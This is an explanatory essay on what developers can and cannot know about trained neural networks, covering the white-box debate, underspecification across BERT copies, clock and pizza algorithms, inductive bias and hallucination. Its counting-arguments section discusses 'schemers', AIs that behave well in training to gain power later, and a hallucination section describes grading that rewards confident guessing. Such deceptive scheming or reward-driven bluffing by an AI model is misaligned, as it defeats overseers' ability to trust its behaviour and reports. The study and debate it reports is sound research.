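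The critics have in mind a different case, in which the unwanted aim helps the network score well. *Some quick thoughts* describes a network that has an aim unrelated to human welfare and understands that it must score well for now. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score, with no pressure to change its aim. Which of these networks training would find depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Being able to compute the gradient isn't enough to determine this.

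Byrnes also objected that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspected that the brain edits desires with a cruder method than gradient descent, and that future AI might work more like a brain than a language model. Belrose saw no reason to expect the human reward system to remove every secret desire. She said her case did not depend on language models and covered almost any AI that developers align by white-box optimisation.

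Byrnes thinks the comparison with children confuses two accounts of child-rearing. In one, parents and society shape a child through rewards and examples. In the other, which he finds more likely, evolution has already given children drives that make them want to fit in and care about others. He says crediting parents with kind children is almost like crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of child-rearing is weak evidence that outside rewards can instil good values in a system without those drives.

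Belrose pointed out that the brain's innate reward system changes connections directly, like a crude white-box method, and reliably produces empathy and parental instincts from signals simple enough for genes to encode. Byrnes replied that a simple solution is not much help to people who don't know what it is.

### Soares and Pope

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, skimmed the essay and posted a short reply. He wrote that having a network's weights is very far from understanding what goes on inside it. He said the weights gave him some hope, but that interpretability research was moving slowly. He also expected that once researchers understood networks, they would learn to make them more capable before they learned to make them safe.

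Pope answered that Soares had misread the white-box argument. He said the claim was that white-box optimisation is better than black-box optimisation at controlling systems, even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works. He said this had almost nothing to do with interpretability.

Pope was right that this is a separate claim, and a reply about interpretability does not refute it. But Soares's reading was understandable, because Belrose had described networks as easy to analyse, and "white box" suggests to most readers that someone can see how the system works.

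Pope's claim is also less secure than it looked in 2023. White-box optimisation is far more computationally efficient, since one backward pass gives what would otherwise take billions of trials. But in later experiments, evolution strategies, which use only scores, brought language models to about the same accuracy as a gradient-based method did. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the length of its answers, some of the gradient-based runs learned to produce nonsense and none of the score-only runs did. A stronger penalty for straying from the original model fixed this. This is one experiment on one kind of reward, but it suggests that access to gradients helps developers raise a score without making the score a better guide to what they want.

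### What both sides could accept

Byrnes tried to end the argument over words with two statements that he hoped everybody would accept.

- **Explaining an output.** Suppose a language model reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, and someone asks why it didn't output "banana". Finding a satisfying, intuitive answer might take decades of work. In this respect language models are unlike bridges, aeroplanes and the Linux kernel.
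- **Access to the insides.** The people who train a language model can view any of its billions of weights and activations, and can run gradient descent on the weights. In this respect language models are unlike the brains of animals.

He then asked both sides to stop using "black box" and "white box" and say what they meant. People in different fields use the terms differently, he wrote, and neither statement alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic about AI, though each could be part of a longer argument.

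This is sensible advice for a debate about risk, because the two sides disagree about the missing steps of the longer argument. Belrose trusted gradient-based training to produce good behaviour without an explanation, so she could accept that explaining an output might take decades and still think developers safe. Soares could expect disaster even if he accepted that developers have full access. In optimisation, there is less need to drop the words, because everyone agrees that they are about derivatives.

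### Would it take decades?

Some readers immediately doubted the estimate Byrnes made in December 2023. Kaj Sotala guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than a decade, unless developers kept switching to architectures with entirely different mechanisms. Sotala would accept "might take decades" if it meant at least a 10 percent chance of taking that long.

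Another commenter, tailcalled, suggested looking for the answer in the training data. If many examples pushed the model towards "apple", and there was a logical reason for those examples to be there, tailcalled would basically count that as success. This would explain why the model has the tendency, but not how the weights turn that particular prompt into "apple", which is closer to what Byrnes was asking.

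Sixteen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an answer of the kind Byrnes wanted in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can follow some of the steps between question and answer. They work with features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see what changes. (How often such methods succeed, and how far to trust them, is a matter for the section on explaining failures from inside the model.)

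"Why Austin and not Sacramento?" is much like Byrnes's question, "why apple and not banana?", and the answer, that the model went from Dallas to Texas to the capital of Texas, is short and intuitive. Decades already looks like too long an estimate for explaining simple factual answers. Byrnes's question was easier than it might seem because it asked only about the difference between two outputs, which can be explained without accounting for everything else the network was doing.

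Why a model produced a particular output is, in most cases, still an open question. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. An answer that is hundreds of words long and contains a mistake could involve a great many circuits.

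Belrose doubted that a full explanation of a language model would ever satisfy Byrnes, because a complete description would be too complex for anyone to hold in mind and so could never be intuitive. She argued that people can interpret selected parts, and that different interpretations suit different purposes, as with a poem. In her view, waiting decades for the complete answer would be a mistake, because only partial answers can be intuitive.

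Byrnes was also estimating an amount of work, and thirty years of work for one person is about a year for a team of thirty, if they can divide it up. Anthropic already uses an AI system to describe what individual features represent, so people don't have to do all of the work. Amodei bet in April 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for it to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But both the bet and the goal are about finding faults, and a test could detect that a model tends to lie without explaining any particular lie.

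### "Grown, not built"

Developers often compare models to living things to explain why they don't fully understand them. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei writes that a food delivery app lets him tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody can say in detail why a model summarising a financial document chose one word over another. He compares training a model to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow but not its exact shape. Developers likewise choose the architecture, the type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the model form during training.

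Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar phrase in a much more alarming argument. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) predicts that an artificial superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Its second chapter is titled *Grown, Not Crafted*, and the chapter's online material explains that AIs violate many of the assumptions people make about human inventions. According to the review in Lawfare, this is one of the core sources of danger in the book. Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's founders, expresses a related worry without the metaphor of growth. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), he treats a model's awareness of its own situation as a symptom of something very complex inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict. He finds that frightening whether or not the model is conscious.

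The comparison is right about the division of labour, in which people decide on the conditions and a process they don't control in detail produces the parts. It also helps to explain how a company can make something it doesn't understand, which sounds absurd if one thinks of a manufactured product like a toaster. Trott notes that "grow" suits this because it can describe what the gardener does as well as what the plant does.

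Trott still has mixed feelings about the slogan. A newcomer learns from it that something is poorly understood, as dark matter and anaesthesia are, but not what or why. Trott prefers to separate two gaps in our knowledge of language models. First, they acquire abilities that nobody explicitly trained into them, and there is no thorough theory of which abilities to expect. Second, researchers know the value of each weight and the mathematics of each step but mostly don't know which behaviours the parts produce.

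He imagines a machine of cogs and levers that people train to give off certain patterns of exhaust fumes. It learns to do this and, to everyone's surprise, also learns to drive. The trainers know exactly what they trained it to do and can look at every cog, but they don't know why it drives or which cogs do the steering. This example involves nothing alive and explains the problem better than the plant does.

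The plant comparison is also misleading about what developers can do. Backpropagation computes how a small change to each weight would affect a network's loss, and a gardener has no similar way to compute how changes to a plant's cells would affect its height. A developer can also repeat a training run by fixing the random seed and the other conditions, whereas a gardener cannot grow exactly the same plant twice. Pope and Belrose were right to stress this access, which people would probably underestimate if they heard only that models are "grown".

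The slogan is equally weak as evidence about risk. Amodei uses it and thinks researchers have a realistic chance of learning to diagnose models in time. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about how models are made, but conclude that building a superintelligence this way would kill everyone. They disagree with Amodei about how quickly understanding will improve and what a powerful AI would do in the meantime, and the comparison with gardening doesn't bear on either question.

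In place of a metaphor, Trott writes that engineers know what they train a language model to do and how they train it, but often don't know why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them.

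## Why good training performance does not identify the mechanism

Developers mostly judge whether a model has learned what they wanted by its score on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. A high score does not show that the model computes what they intended, because a different computation might produce the same score.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the data, but they would not help a clinic that wanted a prediction before a doctor had looked at the lesion.

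In that case the data rewarded the wrong method, and another network trained on the same photographs would probably have learned it too. D'Amour and colleagues were more interested in cases where the data do not settle the matter. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out examples. Which one it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed. (The single example used to train the two-parameter model left a question of this kind open, since 6x and x + 5 both fit it.)

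D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D for which they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so only that difference can be estimated from early data. If β is 0.3 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.1 a day. It is also 0.1 if β is 0.15 and D is 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but about 6 percent of the population is infected at the peak in the first and about 30 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

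Developers can investigate which kind of problem a model has by retraining it with different seeds and testing each version on unusual inputs. A fault that appears in every version probably reflects something in the data or the architecture, whereas a fault that appears in only some versions is one that training neither required nor ruled out.

### A hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned a hundred copies of BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. Each copy was trained to decide, given two sentences, whether the second must be true if the first is. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

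On ordinary held-out sentences, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two copies agreed on about 93 percent of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. This shortcut often works on ordinary data, but it fails on the pair "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

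| Type of sentence pair (correct answer "no") | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped: "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

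Guessing would score 50 percent on each row, so many copies did far worse than chance, as one would expect from a model that follows the shortcut. All hundred copies failed on passives, so whatever causes that failure is common to all of them. On swapped subjects and objects, the results varied by chance from copy to copy. The ordinary test could not have been used to find the best copy, because all of them looked the same on it.

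McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss has many low points that the training procedure is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences decide where it ends up. They also expected the copies to vary even more if each had its own pre-training run.

D'Amour and colleagues applied the same idea to image recognition, medical imaging, language and predicting patients' health from their records. In every field, they found that scores on tests of unusual inputs depended on arbitrary choices that barely affected the ordinary score. For example, they trained 50 copies of a common image classifier that differed only in their random seeds, and the copies' accuracy on ordinary photographs varied by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

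The same thing happened with a much simpler model that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions that used different variants from these groups and tuned them on mostly British data. The versions' accuracy was about the same on British people but varied widely on others. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135, so the British results were little help in choosing a version for other people.

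These experiments are old, and their models are small by today's standards. But Hoy and colleagues compared evolution strategies with a gradient-based method and found that newer models with similar scores can also differ in other ways.

### Two ways to add on a clock

The BERT copies behaved differently on unusual sentences. But even when a problem is small enough to test every possible input, we can't tell the mechanism from the answers.

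Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their networks used 59 numbers instead of 12, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, few enough to check every answer.

Most of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Earlier work had found a network that then added the two angles by multiplying coordinates, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. A transformer's attention step can do the multiplication.

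They also trained networks whose attention was fixed, which made multiplication hard, and found a method they call the pizza algorithm:

1. Place both numbers on the circle.
2. Average the two points. This gives a point inside the circle, halfway between them.
3. Find the direction of that point from the centre, double the angle, and read off the answer.

The doubling is necessary because pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, but sometimes on opposite sides of it. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees:

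| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: total angle | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 390°, the same as 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 | 180° and 210° | 390°, the same as 30° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 | 30° and 210° | 240° | none | 0 |

Doubling 15 degrees gives 30, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is the same angle as 30, so both methods correctly give 1 for the top two rows. The pizza algorithm can't work out 1 + 7, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so it can't distinguish the two sums, whose answers are 8 and 10.

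With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on a circle, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by arranging the numbers in a different order on each of several circles, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a pizza network down to one circle, it answered 32.8 percent of the questions correctly. With three circles it answered 91.4 percent correctly, while a clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

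Telling the pizza and clock algorithms apart required looking at the networks' output scores as well as their final answers. The pizza algorithm should favour the correct answer more strongly when the two numbers are close together on the circle, because their midpoint is then further from the centre. The clock algorithm should favour it equally for all pairs. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. Some other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, or did something more complicated that did not use a circle.

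### When two mechanisms count as the same

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since disputed that these are two mechanisms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to a standard method of searching a network of connected points, which people still call the same method even though programmers can write it in different ways and the resulting machine code may look very different.

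The networks' algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Each circle in the networks gives less exact information than a remainder, because its units respond to a group of answers that are neighbours on that circle. Only the correct answer belongs to the right group on every circle. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks of up to four layers, and the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the problem size. On this account, the clock and pizza algorithms compute the information from each circle differently but combine it in the same way.

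Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the clock algorithm, as first described, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded one clock network and one pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues and examined all the first-layer units for a given circle together. In both networks, the values reaching these units formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points on a circle would produce.

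Zhong and colleagues had still found a real difference. When they reduced each network to a single circle, the pizza network failed completely at certain distances between the two numbers, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. A description of what the networks have in common can reasonably treat the mechanisms as the same, but it leaves out the details needed to predict which questions a damaged network will get wrong.

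Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a general criterion by which two explanations are equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. To apply it without writing out either explanation, they make variants of each model by altering parts that do not matter for the task. Then they check whether a model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is near 1 if the activations do not distinguish the two models and near 0 if they do.

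They first tested the method on programs they already understood, which checked whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates. All the networks built from them were at least 96 percent accurate. The sorting programs had an average similarity score of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. Different ways of sorting were therefore partly similar under this method, which suggests that being "the same mechanism" is a matter of degree.

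Sun and Toneva then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Models within a family scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while models from different families scored 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits for the task. (A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of a behaviour.) The result also held across sizes, since Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters appeared to work in the same way. But the method needs a list of the parts that matter for a task, and for these models other researchers had already done that work. (Several circuits can also pass the same tests within a single fixed network, which is a separate problem for the section on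 explaining failures from inside the model.)

### What narrows the choice

Many different functions can fit the same training data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ such functions. If a learner sees the right answers for 64 of the combinations, about 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with all of them, and between them these functions give every possible set of answers to the other 64. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than guessing on the combinations it hadn't seen. Real networks do much better when the target function is simple, so something besides fit to the training data must influence which function they learn.

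Many functions can fit the same training data, and the inductive bias of the architecture and training method determines which one a network learns. To measure the architecture's part in this, Mingard and colleagues gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. A given simple function, meaning one whose list of outputs can be compressed into a short description, turned up far more often than a given complicated one. Each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability of a given function but also roughly doubled the number of functions, so the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one.

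A function that depends on only one of the seven inputs helps explain the preference for simplicity. The network can compute it with a few of its weights, and many of the others can vary without changing the answer. A complicated function constrains nearly all the weights, so far fewer combinations of values compute it.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still around 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but this was no longer enough to offset the huge number of complicated functions. After training, these networks fitted the 64 examples perfectly, but when the target was simple they did much worse on the rest than the earlier networks. Because little else had changed, this is good evidence that the bias was responsible for the earlier success. On very complicated targets, both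 kinds of network did badly.

Architecture also affects whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found mostly the pizza algorithm in networks that could not easily multiply. BERT's bias was probably strong enough to rule out nonsense on ordinary sentences but too weak to determine whether word order mattered in sentences with swapped words.

An earlier version of the same paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), discusses a comparison between gradient descent and random sampling. Random sampling draws parameters repeatedly, discards every set that gets a training example wrong, and records the functions that the remaining sets compute. For many datasets and architectures, each function is about as likely to come from this procedure as from gradient descent with random starting points. Mingard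 and colleagues found this for their yes-or-no functions as well. On this evidence, gradient descent mainly finds the functions that random sampling would eventually find, but faster, and the preference for simple functions comes largely from the way parameters map onto functions.

However, it is only an approximation, and these are classification tasks on which networks can fit every example. Hoy and colleagues found differences between two ways of training a language model, which suggests that the training method still matters for language models.

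### Counting arguments

An important question in the debate about risks from AI is whether we can predict what training will find by counting the possible outcomes. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, wrote a report about "schemers", AIs that behave well during training in order to gain power and pursue other goals later. The counting argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to earn a high score without scheming, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them would give it a reason to behave well for now. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version, that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer and the possibility deserves real weight.

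In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for their AI Optimists blog, Belrose and Pope replied that a parallel argument wrongly predicts that networks will memorise their training examples instead of generalising. The argument is that a network that memorises can do almost anything on new inputs, while one that generalises has to do something specific, so we should expect networks to memorise. They applied this to a network trained on 992 of the 100 million problems in adding two four-digit numbers, which have 19,999 possible sums. Among the functions that get all 992 right, the share that gets at least half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate.

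Limits on what networks can represent do not explain why they generalise. Belrose and Pope cite work in which researchers deliberately trained networks to be perfect on the training set and very poor on everything else. Those networks were close in parameter space to networks that generalised well, but ordinary training still did not produce them.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. They also doubt that AIs have countable goals, since on their view a "goal" is just a convenient way to describe a pattern in a system's behaviour. They conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

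Several commenters replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings, so counting settings instead of functions should lead us to expect networks to generalise. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this reply, since counting functions predicts that networks will fail to generalise, while sampling parameters comes close to what training finds. The parallel argument therefore refutes counts that treat every function as equally likely. This was a fair criticism of Carlsmith's stricter version, but it doesn't rule out better counts.

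A better counting argument would have to establish that schemers take up a large share of the parameter settings, and nobody in the exchange measured that share. One commenter, sceptical of the argument, asked what counting added once some outcomes were far more probable than others. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, nearly every possible guess at its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

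The same commenter described an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. An AI trained to collect the coin learned to go right instead. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels, the AI learned to go after the coin. Countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels, but training didn't find them.

This example is hard to apply to scheming because the mistaken rule in the game lost points as soon as the coin moved, whereas a schemer would lose none. The outcome therefore depends on inductive bias, as in the dispute over the white-box argument. Belrose and Pope think this bias favours honesty, partly because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on subtle cues. A commenter who disagreed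 replied that anyone worried about powerful AI already assumes that training has produced a system capable of long-term planning and deception.

The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* uses a nineteenth-century puzzle to show how much a count depends on the space chosen. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer depends on how the line is drawn. It is one third if you pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

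A critic in the comments replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any reasonable space. The author compared this to evolution, which produces legs easily even though very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse would produce an animal with legs. The author allowed that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers train these systems.

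That seems about right, and it is a reason not to be confident on either side. Refuting a bad argument for scheming is not enough to bring the probability of scheming down to 0.1 percent. Belrose and Pope also write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise the way people want. That is true of ordinary inputs, but on unusual sentences the BERT copies generalised the way people wanted only some of the time, depending on the seed.

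### Learning from repeated runs

Training a hundred models and counting how many have a trait avoids the problem of choosing a space, because it directly measures what training produces. It would miss a scheming model that passed every test. For traits that tests detect, differences between runs can also help researchers find which internal structure goes with which behaviour.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, reused McCoy's hundred BERT models. They mixed the parameters of pairs of models in different proportions and measured each mixture's loss on ordinary sentences. The models fell into two groups. When both models came from the same group, the loss stayed low at every proportion, but when they came from different groups, it rose to a peak at intermediate proportions.

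Two models can behave identically and still have a hump between them. In the two-parameter model, 2 and 3 compute exactly the same function as −2 and −3, but halfway between them both parameters are zero and the loss is 36. The two groups, however, did differ in behaviour. Models in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. A model's position relative to the two groups predicted its accuracy on the trick sentences much better than the usual measure of how steeply the loss rises around it. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups on two other tasks, including judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

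Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers, explains the reasoning in a September 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. In a single finished model, a structure and a behaviour may occur together by chance. If they rise and fall together across many training runs that differ only in their random choices, they are probably linked.

Another possible explanation for the BERT groups was that the worse models were slower and would have joined the better group with more training. Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, describes how the team used checkpoints to test this. Some models near the boundary did move to the better group, but those near the middle of either group became more firmly attached to it as training went on, so the groups could trap a model.

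A correlation across runs between the structure and the behaviour doesn't show that one causes the other, because an early accident in training might produce both. Saphra accepts that causal claims need interventions. Repeated runs can also take a lot of compute. Fine-tuning BERT a hundred times takes little, but researchers rarely get to study more than one training run of a large language model, or even its intermediate checkpoints.

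## Explaining a trait by its training history

McCoy's hundred copies of BERT show how often training produces the word-overlap shortcut, but not why training favours it or what a particular copy's weights do when it answers wrongly. Biologists asked the same two questions about animals long before anyone trained a neural network, and much of their vocabulary applies to models too.

### Two kinds of cause

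In 1961 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes from ultimate causes, using bird migration as an example. Proximate causes answer "how" questions, such as how a bird's brain finds the way, while ultimate causes answer "why" questions, such as why birds evolved to migrate (Scientific American, *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?*). Mayr called ultimate causes "causes that have a history" (quoted in The Philosophers' Magazine, *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*).

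For neural networks, the counterpart of a proximate cause is a mechanism explanation, which describes how the network's parts produce a trait when it occurs. The counterpart of an ultimate cause is a selection explanation, which describes why a trait is present, based on what training or breeding favoured. One selection explanation of BERT's mistakes is that the shortcut usually gave the right answer on the training sentences. A list of the weights that detect shared words would be part of a mechanism explanation. Someone could know either explanation without knowing the other.

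In 1963 the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen asked four questions about behaviour instead of two. Boise State University's *Tinbergen’s Four Questions* sorts them under Mayr's two headings. They transfer to a language model roughly as follows:

| Question | A songbird's song | A model that invents court cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Which brain areas and hormones control singing? | Which weights and activations produce the false name? |
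| Development | How did this bird learn to sing? | At what point in training did the habit appear? |
| Function | How does singing help birds to reproduce? | How did inventing cases lower the loss or raise the reward? |
| Evolution | What did the bird's ancestors sing? | Which earlier models, data and code did the developers reuse? |

These categories fit trained models loosely because a single training run combines roles that evolution and development play separately in animals. Selection acted on a songbird's ancestors before the bird grew from an egg, whereas gradient descent acts on the same model that ends up with the trait. Even for animals, the categories are untidy. *Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020) argues that Mayr's distinction doesn't map cleanly onto Tinbergen's four questions, and Taborsky (2014) quotes Tinbergen describing his own classification as "pragmatic rather than logical".

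### Can selection explain an individual?

Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection explains why an individual has its traits, or only why a population is made up as it is. Elliott Sober took the second view in 1984. *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation* illustrates his view with a woman who only goes out with blue-eyed men. Her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom, who is one of them, has blue eyes, since he would have had them anyway.

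Karen Neander replied that natural selection is cumulative. A mutation that improves the lens of an eye is likely to appear only in a population where simpler eyes are already common, and selection made them common. Past selection therefore helps to explain how an animal with a good eye came to be born. Defenders of Sober's position answer that this explains why an animal with good eyes exists instead of a different animal without them, but not why this particular animal has good eyes instead of bad ones. They argue that if selection had gone differently, its parents would never have met and it would not exist.

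Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, calls the two positions the Negative View and the Positive View. Birch (2012), in *The negative view of natural selection*, objects that the negative argument makes the reach of a biological theory depend on metaphysical claims about identity and relies on a faulty test of explanatory relevance. Cheng, in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, thinks the two sides are partly explaining different things. He also describes cases where the Negative View fails by its own standards, such as when organisms acquire genes from other organisms during their lives.

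A network in training is like Cheng's organisms in that the same network lacks a trait at one checkpoint and has it at a later one because of the updates in between. We don't need a theory of identity to say that training explains why this model has the trait instead of lacking it.

Sober's point does apply when developers choose between finished models. Suppose a developer trained McCoy's hundred copies and released the one that scored 66 percent on sentences with subject and object swapped. That choice would explain why the released model is fairly good at such sentences, but not how that copy became good at them while others scored zero. The difference arose from the random starting weights of each copy's classifier and the order of its training examples. People who say that a model behaves well "because developers selected for it" may mean either the choice between finished models or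 the changes made during training, and only those changes explain what the weights contain.

### Hallucination as a result of training and grading

Hallucination, the confident production of plausible falsehoods, is a good behaviour to explain both ways because researchers have seriously attempted each. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a selection explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

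Their argument about pre-training compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. A language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the test − V/E − δ

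where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the accepted statements appear in the model's own output and how often they appear in the training text.

Suppose a model knows nothing about someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 days. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so it rejects them all. It is therefore wrong on every true statement, which is half the test. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

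A model could avoid the bound by always saying "I don't know", but it would then have a large δ. Pre-training tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability in total, scaling them all up or down would lower the loss, so gradient descent has a reason to correct it. (Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text. They expect real text, with its mistakes, to make matters worse.)

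For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. This follows from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect about 20 percent of the birthdays people ask about to be missing from the data, and the model to get at least that share wrong.

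Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often does not, because developers try to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined are graded this way, and the tenth may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains false details.

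"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state a confidence target. With a target of 90 percent, a correct answer would gain one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would score zero. The expected score for a guess with probability p of being right is then p − 9(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is more than 0.9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, gives one of several explanations of hallucination based on training or on what training can achieve. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites it alongside a proof that no language model can be right on every input and the finding that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, which reinforcement learning then rewards. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a program with a database of answers, a calculator and the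 reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate.

### Hallucination as the work of a circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts that produce hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They used circuit tracing, which maps how features inside a model influence one another on a particular prompt.

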